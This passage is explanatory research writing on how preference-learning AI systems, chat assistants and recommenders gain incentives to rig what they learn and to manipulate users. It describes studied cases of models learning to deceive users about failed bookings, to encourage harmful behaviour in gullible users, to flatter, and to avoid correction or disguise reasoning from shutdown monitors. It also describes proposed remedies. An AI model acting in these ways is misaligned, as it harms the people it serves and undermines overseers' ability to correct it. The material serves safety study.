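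Unriggable is a weaker condition, requiring only that the expected reward function, the average of the possible ones weighted by their probabilities, is the same for every policy. In both of the first two rows, this average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. Armstrong's post *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, traces this condition to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence, under which a person's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold after seeing the evidence. Looking at a tossed coin satisfies the rule, but turning it to heads before looking does not.

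In the third row, the expected reward function depends on which parent the child asks, so the process is riggable. The child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother.

The second row is harder to classify. In one possible world, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the process were uninfluenceable, banker would have a fixed probability of being the right goal in this world. But a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banker is right, which is possible only if that probability is 1. A child who asks the father becomes certain that doctor is right, which is possible only if it is 0. No fact about this world determines which goal is right, and the child's goal depends on which parent it asks.

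This does no harm as long as the child can't predict the answers, because asking either parent is worth 5.5 points on average. But if the child overhears that the mother will say banker, asking her becomes worth 10 points, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. The process is now riggable, even though the learning rule hasn't changed. An uninfluenceable process can't become riggable in this way.

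### Why unriggable is not enough

An unriggable process can allow manipulation even without extra information. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a program that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its colour, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the colours, so that if it plays white, it is rewarded when black wins.

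The process is unriggable because "white wins" and "black wins" each have a 50% chance of becoming the goal whether or not the program makes the swap. But the program should still make it, since losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Unriggability keeps the overall chance of each goal the same but doesn't restrict which goal applies in which circumstances. Similarly, a feed could class the same share of viewers as cooking fans but show cooking content to the wrong ones.

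Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes lead to the same best behaviour. This is consistent with the chess example because the uninfluenceable version may need very strange goals. To reproduce the child's second case, the right goal in the world where both parents say banker has to be 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which gives the correct average but is not advice any parent would give.

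### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead a system to do worse on every goal it might learn. Suppose that in the third row of the table, asking the mother also takes away 1 point, whichever career the child pursues.

| | Scored by the banker goal | Scored by the doctor goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says banker | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says doctor | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother under either goal. But a child who asks the mother is scored by the banker goal and gets 9, while one who asks the father is scored by the doctor goal and gets 1. The child therefore asks the mother, giving up a point under either goal in order to be scored by the one that gives the higher total.

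Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove that any riggable process would accept one if its goals were replaced with suitably chosen ones. A given riggable system may not behave this way, though, because its actual goals may give it no reason to.

An earlier post by Armstrong, *Reward function learning: the learning process*, describes a robot that can set its own goal to cooking or washing by pushing a lever. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then walk over to set the lever to cooking. The walk produces nothing useful, but setting the lever makes the pizzas count toward the robot's goal.

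A system may also avoid learning. In an example from the post introducing the paper, an AI system has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one of whom always lies. As a precaution, it adopts a guard's answer only once it is 99% sure that he is the truthful one. Suppose it is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say cake, and could score more easily by pursuing death. It then does best to stop investigating, or to take control of the guard and make him say death before it reaches 99%. According to the post, a system that only approximates Bayesian updating, as large systems generally must, may also be able to exploit it.

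### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a message in an envelope. If a system is told to pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect the message. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. Writing a message then doesn't help the system, because its own message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

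The general method uses a fixed reference policy. For each possible world, it works out which histories that policy would have produced and what the original learning process would have concluded from them:

P(R | world) = sum over histories of P(history | reference policy, world) × P(R | history)

The right goal now depends only on the world. If the reference policy is to ask the mother, the child's goal is whatever she would say. The child can still ask the father, but his answer matters only as evidence about hers.

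To test this, Armstrong and colleagues put a robot in a grid of 12 squares. The father is one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money to the north is worth 10 under the banker goal, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under the doctor goal. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The robot adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, its goal stays half banker and half doctor. A second robot uses the counterfactual method, with going to the mother as its reference policy. The researchers trained both robots with Q-learning, running it 1,000 times for each setup.

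| What the robot knows | Ordinary robot, by the goal it adopts | Ordinary robot, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the robot doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary robot walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then walks back for the money. The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money.

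The second case is more worrying. The ordinary robot could predict that either parent would say doctor, so it asks neither. Its goal therefore stays half banker, which makes the money worth 5 points to it, and it collects the money even though both parents want it to fetch the stethoscope. In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it fetches what the mother considers the wrong object.

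The mother's answer is correct in these experiments only because the researchers chose a reference policy that goes to her. If the policy had gone to the father, the counterfactual robot in the first case would have fetched the stethoscope. The experiments show that the method removes the robot's reasons to ask pointless questions or avoid useful ones, but they don't test whether the reference policy was a good choice. The robot also had an exact model of how the parents would answer.

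### What the remedy needs

An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. In Armstrong's earlier post, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. The rules "ask the adult", "ask the infant" and "ask the adult and do the opposite" are all equally uninfluenceable. A process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable. For a feed, one candidate reference is the random feed that Carroll and colleagues used to define natural preference shifts, though its results would depend on the catalogue.

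The system must also predict what a person would have said without its influence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the system can learn to do this if the process that produces people's answers is stable and works the same way with and without its influence. That is plausible for a parent who has one opinion and states it when asked. It is much less plausible for a viewer who has used a feed for three years, because nobody can observe the same viewer without those three years. A comparison group would show what similar people say on average, which may differ from what that viewer would have said.

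Even a correct prediction can lead the system to ignore a real request. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual learner may disregard a change that people actually make to its goal if they wouldn't have made it under the reference policy. If the viewer took up baking because of the feed and now asks for bread recipes, the feed would keep choosing content as if she had never started baking. Some people would call that protection from manipulation, but she might reasonably feel that the feed was ignoring her request.

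Cooperative IRL doesn't need a reference policy. It treats the person's true reward function as a fact about the world and her behaviour as evidence of it, an approach Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training assistants this way, argues that this removes incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function rather than on human feedback. But the designers still have to specify how behaviour relates to the true reward, since behaviour alone can't show this. Everitt and colleagues note that the usual Boltzmann model doesn't describe answers the system has tampered with. If the feed's timing led the viewer to say cooking, a direct learner using that model would treat her answer as ordinary evidence of what she wants.

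Both methods leave the system with a reason to seek more information. Seeking information is often desirable, but Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that forcibly interrogates its user about her preferences. The car that brakes in front of a driver to see how she reacts is a milder case.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objects that protecting the learned goal doesn't protect the person. Suppose the system is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. Nothing it does can change that goal, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, yet the system could score well by giving the teacher drugs that make people smile. The commenter suggests a better definition would need to represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the world.

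Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take a similar approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, which they describe as generalising several earlier proposals, including that of Armstrong and colleagues. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. The system scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, so a plan gets no extra reward for changing the viewer's beliefs.

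The system may still change her beliefs as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues must therefore also assume that the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They call proving this an open challenge. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the scores, so the builders also need a causal model they trust of the person.

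### Letting people correct the goal later

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while the system is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. The builders of an uninfluenceable process must decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". In an earlier post, Armstrong suggested that a little rigging might be worth accepting in exchange for other benefits, and that researchers should look for ways to measure and limit it.

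Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the system evaluates its plans by its current goal, so it gains nothing by switching to an easier one later. In their example, a program is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the error if the program passes by.

The program's next move depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later actions, it will avoid the user and carry on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present goal will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid her, so it passes her, receives the correction and collects diamonds. The second kind of planning is useful here because it fails to predict that the correction will change the program's goal.

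*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025; preprint revised August 2026) also tries to remove the incentive to avoid correction. A program in a grid has to reach a target, and on the way it must cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request. Pressing a button elsewhere in the grid blocks such requests. If the builders only forbid the program to refuse requests, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

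Hudson's method lets the program refuse any request at no cost, then scores each action as follows:

score = predicted long-run reward if the program refuses updates + a small bonus if it accepts them

Since refusing carries no penalty, the detour to the button only wastes time and lowers the first term. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. The program goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks it to. It doesn't avoid a shutdown to protect its later score, because it counts only the score for its present action.

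Hudson reports that the method worked in grid experiments, and that describing it in a prompt greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. The argument holds only if blocking a request always lowers the program's score, which pressing the button would not do if it were directly on the program's route. The method also covers only whether a system accepts the changes people send through the proper channel. If the system has influenced what those people want, their corrections will reflect that influence.

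## Chat assistants that learn from their users' approval

A chat assistant can infer what people want from ratings during training. Some assistants also do this during use, by keeping a memory of each person's past conversations and using it to answer them. Training affects everyone who uses the model, while a memory affects only that person.

The raters may be paid workers or the users themselves. The model generally has no information about the paid worker judging its answers. A user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to an answer to her own question, often after telling the assistant a good deal about herself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that developers have reason to want users' ratings because they are free, arrive continuously, and reflect what keeps people using a product. These ratings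 also let a model adapt to individuals, including to their weaknesses.

Developers now often add synthetic examples to the ratings used in this stage of training, basing them on a written description of how the model should behave, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. But human feedback is still central, and most of it records what people like at the time rather than what serves them later.

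### A profile that changes after every reply

Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, describe a memory system that leaves the chat model itself unchanged. It handles each exchange in five steps:

1. A small language model reads the recent conversation and writes any preferences it finds on "memory cards". Each card has a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step".
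2. When the user asks something, the system looks up cards that might apply and ranks them by their relevance to the question and their fit with her profile, which is a list of numbers.
3. The top cards go into the chat model's instructions, and the chat model writes the reply.
4. The system scores the user's next message. Words such as "redo" count as −1, and words such as "thanks" count for up to +1.
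5. The score changes her profile, and so the ranking of cards for her next question.

The change in step 5 is proportional to

credit × (score of her message − her usual score) × (cards used − cards expected)

The last bracket compares the cards in the instructions with the average of those the system might have picked. "Credit" is a guess at how much the choice of cards, rather than the chat model, caused her reaction. If a card closely matched her question, the credit is 0.6 for a positive message but only 0.2 for a strongly negative one, because the chat model probably caused the failure. So if a user's usual score is zero, a wholehearted "thanks" moves the profile towards those cards three times as far as a "redo" moves it away.

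The assistant's replies affect the evidence it learns from. The user's next message is a reaction to a reply that the cards helped to shape, and the system writes the next cards from a conversation that includes that reply. Hao and colleagues call this a "closed loop". For example, a user might ask for a short answer about bread because she is on a train. The system writes a card, keeps its later answers short, and treats her thanks as evidence for the card. She may never see the longer explanation of why her dough doesn't rise, so she has no occasion to ask for more like it.

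The published test could not detect an effect on what users want, because each of its 60 users had a fixed list of preferences. A language model simulated these users in 60 sessions of mathematics and programming. The new design solved about as many tasks as a system that wrote itself a summary after each session (55.2% against 54.4%, an insignificant difference), and its users had to write about 7% less. The card-writing model found 97.5% of the preferences in its own test data, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct. The design relies on the later ranking to keep the mistaken cards out of use.

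### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when a developer trains it directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of their tests. After users talked with the model and rated it, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The updated model then talked with users again. KTO suits this data because, unlike the usual RLHF procedure, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

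No real person took part. Other language models played the users and produced their ratings, starting from about 128,000 situations in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
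| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Training also sharply increased it in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

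These settings involve different kinds of influence. The false booking changes what the user believes. In the therapy-style talk and the political questions, the simulated users already wanted support or agreement, so the model only had to work out what they wanted to hear. The advice setting comes closest to a system that scores higher by changing the person, since the model's answer leads the user to do something that raises her later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is also the least realistic, because the simulated users who chose the harmful action always had a good time.

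Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users, who rewarded sound advice. The rest, whom the researchers call "gameable", still rewarded encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It still learned to tell the two groups apart when the descriptions didn't identify the gullible users.

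A rough calculation shows why average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose an answer scores 1 if the user likes it and −1 if she dislikes it. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement averages −0.96. A model that gives harmful encouragement only to the gameable users and sound advice to everyone else averages 1. Singling out the gameable users adds only 0.04 to the average, but it turns every thumbs-down from those users into a thumbs-up, and training responds to that difference.

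The 2% is a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The model also received a description of each user's character, which a real assistant would have to infer from what the user says. A memory of past conversations makes that easier. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could, even by accident, train an assistant to behave harmfully only when it encounters that user's profile.

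### What safety training and filtering achieved

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was under control. The tests were weak detectors in any case, since the trained model scored no worse on them than the original model when 2% of users were gameable.

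The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they could count as good examples. The researchers tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all, which is harder to recognise as a way of hiding an error.

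The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, it missed much of the subtler manipulation. In the other two settings, it caught most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that it let through.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the text almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, so it can't show whether the model had anything like an intention to manipulate.

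All of this happened with conversations of only one or two steps. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

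OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

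Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users. The model had been trained partly to win users' approval, so a test that measured approval was unlikely to reveal its sycophancy.

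OpenAI's account is first-hand but incomplete evidence. Several things changed at once, and the company did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the flattery the data caused. OpenAI also does not suggest that ChatGPT had changed its users beforehand. Users' existing liking for agreement would be enough to explain what happened.

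OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users tire of flattery, but a user who has come to depend on an assistant might also report being very satisfied with it.

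### How flattery affects the people who receive it

Flattery extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions and statements about personal conduct, and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. The researchers chose posts in which readers had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

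Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured what such answers do. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. The researchers had set up the assistant either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them. Compared with the second group, people who received endorsement:

- rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale
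- were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship
- rated the answers about 9% higher in quality
- were 13% more willing to return to the assistant with similar questions.

The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. In one of them, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement influenced them about as much. Labelling advice as AI-written may therefore offer little protection.

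Each experiment compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral group, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions after one session, not whether anyone later apologised or returned to the assistant. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that an assistant can change what someone believes about a quarrel and what she plans to do about it. They are weaker evidence of a change in her preferences, because she may value the friendship as much as before and simply think that the other person should apologise.

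A developer who trained a model on the higher quality ratings would reward endorsement. Cheng and colleagues infer that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, but they did not train a model on their participants' ratings.

### What users approved of in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in real use. They had language models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by the risk that the user would form false beliefs, hand over her moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or what she did next.

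Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst conversations, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. A few of these users came back to say that the message "wasn't me".

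A second source of evidence was a set of over half a million conversations, collected over about a year, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk. Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often expressing regret, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Developers can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but a user who has come to believe something false has no reason to press thumbs-down.

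These are correlations. People who seek confirmation may give high ratings whatever the assistant says, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same person would have rated a more challenging answer.

They did test whether a preference model (or reward model), which is used in training, favours risky answers as users do. The one they used had been trained by Anthropic to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky answers, they generated 32 answers and picked the one the model scored highest from larger and larger subsets. If the model favoured risky answers, their share of the picks would rise as the subsets grew. The share hardly changed. So this preference model did not make risky answers more common, as raw thumbs data might, but it didn't make them less common either.

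Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before. Training on the approval of users who had changed could produce such a rise, but so could a change in who gives ratings or users becoming more comfortable confiding in an assistant. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

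### Whether changed users change the next model

Two feedback loops could produce a flattering assistant. In the first, people already like agreement, so they rate it highly, and the next model agrees more. The GPT-4o episode is evidence for this loop, though the size of the effect is unknown. In the second, the assistant changes its users, who then rate answers differently and so train a different model. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the first step of this loop, but neither those experiments nor the Claude study tracked how the changed users affected the training of a later model. Glickman and Sharot's experiments on biased judgements traced part of such a loop outside chat.

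As with recommenders, a direct test would randomly assign people to use a flattering or a candid assistant for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same set of answers. Training a separate model on each group's ratings would show whether any difference in the ratings also appears in the models' behaviour.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) offers a mathematical model of the second loop for beliefs. A group of people and AI systems try to estimate some quantity, and each side learns partly from the other. Lock-in means that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched. In the model, it depends on whether

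(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N is the number of agents and the two λs measure how much people trust the AI and how much the AI trusts people. One way to understand the product is as the strength of an echo. When someone's opinion comes back to her through the AI, she may count it as new evidence, and above 1 the echo outgrows the original.

The paper reports 15 simulations at each of three parameter values. At 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. It also did at 1.0, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in every run.

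If the two kinds of trust are equal, the threshold is 0.1 for 101 agents and 0.01 for 10,001, so a large audience seems to need very little trust to go wrong, provided trust stays the same as the audience grows. But an AI system that learns from millions of people may give each person so little weight that the product doesn't rise.

The model also depends on there being a true answer that the group can miss, so the threshold doesn't carry over directly to preferences. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes loss of diversity within a group as an observable sign of lock-in. On a factual question, though, diversity would also fall if an assistant were helping everyone find the right answer.

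## Limiting a system's influence and deciding which preferences count

A company that doesn't want a new feed to change its viewers' tastes could try to forecast the change before release. Carroll and colleagues proposed this in their 2022 paper on recommender systems, and also trained simulated feeds to avoid the predicted changes. To do so, they had to decide which preferences a viewer ought to have had instead.

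### Forecasting what a new feed would do

The forecast uses records of what earlier feeds showed and what viewers clicked. It has four steps:

1. A neural network takes a viewer's history so far and gives a probability for each taste she might have next.
2. A choice model, here the Boltzmann formula corrected for exposure, combines those probabilities with the next screen to predict her next click.
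3. Training adjusts the network until its predicted clicks match the recorded ones.
4. To try out a new feed, the program has it pick a screen, draws a click from the prediction, adds both to her history as if they had happened, and repeats.

Running step 4 many times shows the range of tastes she might end up with. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check a forecast. They trained the network on 7,500 histories, each ten screens long. It then forecast fairly accurately how users' tastes would drift under a random feed, a kind of feed absent from its training data.

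An ordinary recommender earns points only for engagement. The penalised version adds two terms:

score = engagement by her current preferences + engagement by her initial preferences + engagement by her natural preferences

All three terms score the same click. Suppose a feed has turned a viewer who disliked cooking videos into a fan. A cooking video might now be worth 5 by her current preferences, −2 by her initial ones, and −1 by her natural ones, which are those she would have had by now with a random feed. The total is 2, while a news video worth 2 by all three standards would total 6. The feed therefore has much less to gain from making her a fan.

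The researchers first trained and scored four recommenders using the exact rules for how the simulated users changed. These are the average totals per user:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
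| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead had the lowest combined score without the penalty and the highest with it. But the penalised recommenders were trained on the combined score, so their high totals mainly show that the training worked. Plots of users' tastes are better evidence, because they show that tastes stayed closer to their starting point and to their natural drift when the penalty was used. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30% for the recommender that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but it might matter more to a company that sells advertising.

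The penalised long-horizon recommender suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Users' tastes had still changed, and the recommender partly kept serving the old ones. Carroll and colleagues combine several standards partly because they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

A real company wouldn't know the exact rules, so the researchers repeated the training with the neural network simulating the users. Under the true rules, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly but rated the worse recommender at more than twice its true score, possibly because a recommender trained on an imperfect model of people learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

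The method requires the right model of how users choose. It treats the changes a random feed would produce as natural, so its penalties depend on what is in the catalogue. The penalties also discourage welcome changes, such as an interest in astronomy that a random feed would never have started. The method defines a "preference" as whatever drives the next click, which leaves out longer-term aims such as finishing a course.

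Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on real users. Language models that simulate users could be a substitute. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated film viewers used a recommender that offered only action and horror. They came to rate films in those categories higher, especially after more than 20 pages, and tended to rate very different kinds of film lower. However, the models' training data probably included descriptions of this effect of repeated exposure, and the models may be reproducing it, so their ratings are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in people.

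### Removing the reward for changing someone

A penalty makes changing people costly. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove what a system would gain from it, using a path-specific objective.

A recommendation can increase a viewer's later clicks by making her more loyal to the feed, so that she returns more often, or by changing her tastes, so that she clicks more on each visit. The feed's builders decide which of these gains should count. If they exclude gains from changed tastes, extra clicks from greater loyalty still raise the score.

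To calculate this score, the builders must estimate how her tastes would have developed by default. They can simulate a default feed that they trust, apply a rule for how tastes usually drift, or hold her tastes at their current values. Simulating a trusted feed is the most principled option, but it requires a good model of the whole system. Holding her tastes fixed is easy, and it is reasonable if they would have changed little.

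Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a program whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the program can push the person into a river. An ordinary program pushes the person and takes the short path. A program with the path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still standing there after the push. Pushing therefore doesn't raise its score, so it takes the long path.

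If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the program takes the short path. A feed built this way would start showing bread videos to a viewer whose friend had got her into baking. It would do the same if its own recommendations had got her into baking by accident.

In the ice cream example, the builders could subtract points for pushing people into rivers. Penalising changes to preferences is harder, because the builders would need to list every way a person's tastes might change and decide how bad each change is. With a path-specific objective, they only have to specify that the system shouldn't be rewarded for changing people's tastes.

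A test on the simulated news feed from Krueger and colleagues, where seeing a topic always makes users more interested in it, shows the limits of this approach. Farquhar and colleagues changed how population-based training scored the feeds. Users' interests then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. (Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.)

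The drift continued, however, since a feed can change users' preferences without any incentive to do so. Even a feed that chose topics at random caused some drift. An accurate feed caused more, because it kept showing users what they already liked and they came to like it more.

The method therefore depends on the stability that Farquhar and colleagues assume. They suggest that political preferences might be stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also describe a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting, given how he currently sees the world, so a feed that only predicted his interests well would radicalise him. The shifts in opinion on X are another reason to doubt that political preferences are stable, although party identification there held steady.

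The builders also have to decide what to protect from the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues let the feed be rewarded for increasing users' loyalty, because they think a good service may fairly earn it. With a chat assistant, the same loyalty might be a dependence its users would rather not develop.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

The penalty and the path-specific objective both compare a person with a version of her that the system has not influenced. Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine whether the preferences of that version, or of any other, should be decisive.

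In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier instruction or her later one. If its builders trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly.

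The paper compares eight objectives. In this table, a "self" is the person in one of the cognitive states the system's actions could lead to.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reward at each step, by her preferences at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by making her easier to please |
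| Final | Reward at every step, by her preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system gains by changing the self that will judge it |
| Initial | Reward at every step, by her preferences at the start | Her later preferences don't affect the score | It can lock in old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural-shift | Reward at each step, by the preferences she would have had then without the system | She can change her mind without the system's influence counting | It gives up on helping her improve her preferences, and can still reward influence |
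| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, but only with policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | It rules out influence on her preferences | It also rules out helpful influence, and may leave little to do |
| Myopic | Reward at the present step only | The system can't plan to exploit her future preferences | It can still favour clickbait, and it is less capable |
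| Privileged | Reward at every step, by one set of preferences that the builders consider correct | If some preferences are the right ones, the system should serve them | Somebody has to choose them, and serving them can still change her |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every self rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | No self is worse off than without the system | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

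Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat assistants is close to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore get a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

The final objective can reward influence even over a single step. Showing Bob one conspiracy video turns him into someone who scores it at 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The objective doesn't count the opinion Bob held before he watched it.

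Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true set of preferences beneath all this change for the system to find. Even if one exists, finding it would require either correcting for every bias in what people say and do, or getting feedback from people in an ideal state of mind. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases, and nobody can put people in an ideal state of mind.

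### Derek's ambition and other problems with initial preferences

Using a person's initial preferences isn't safe, even though nothing the system does later can alter them. Carroll and colleagues show why with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

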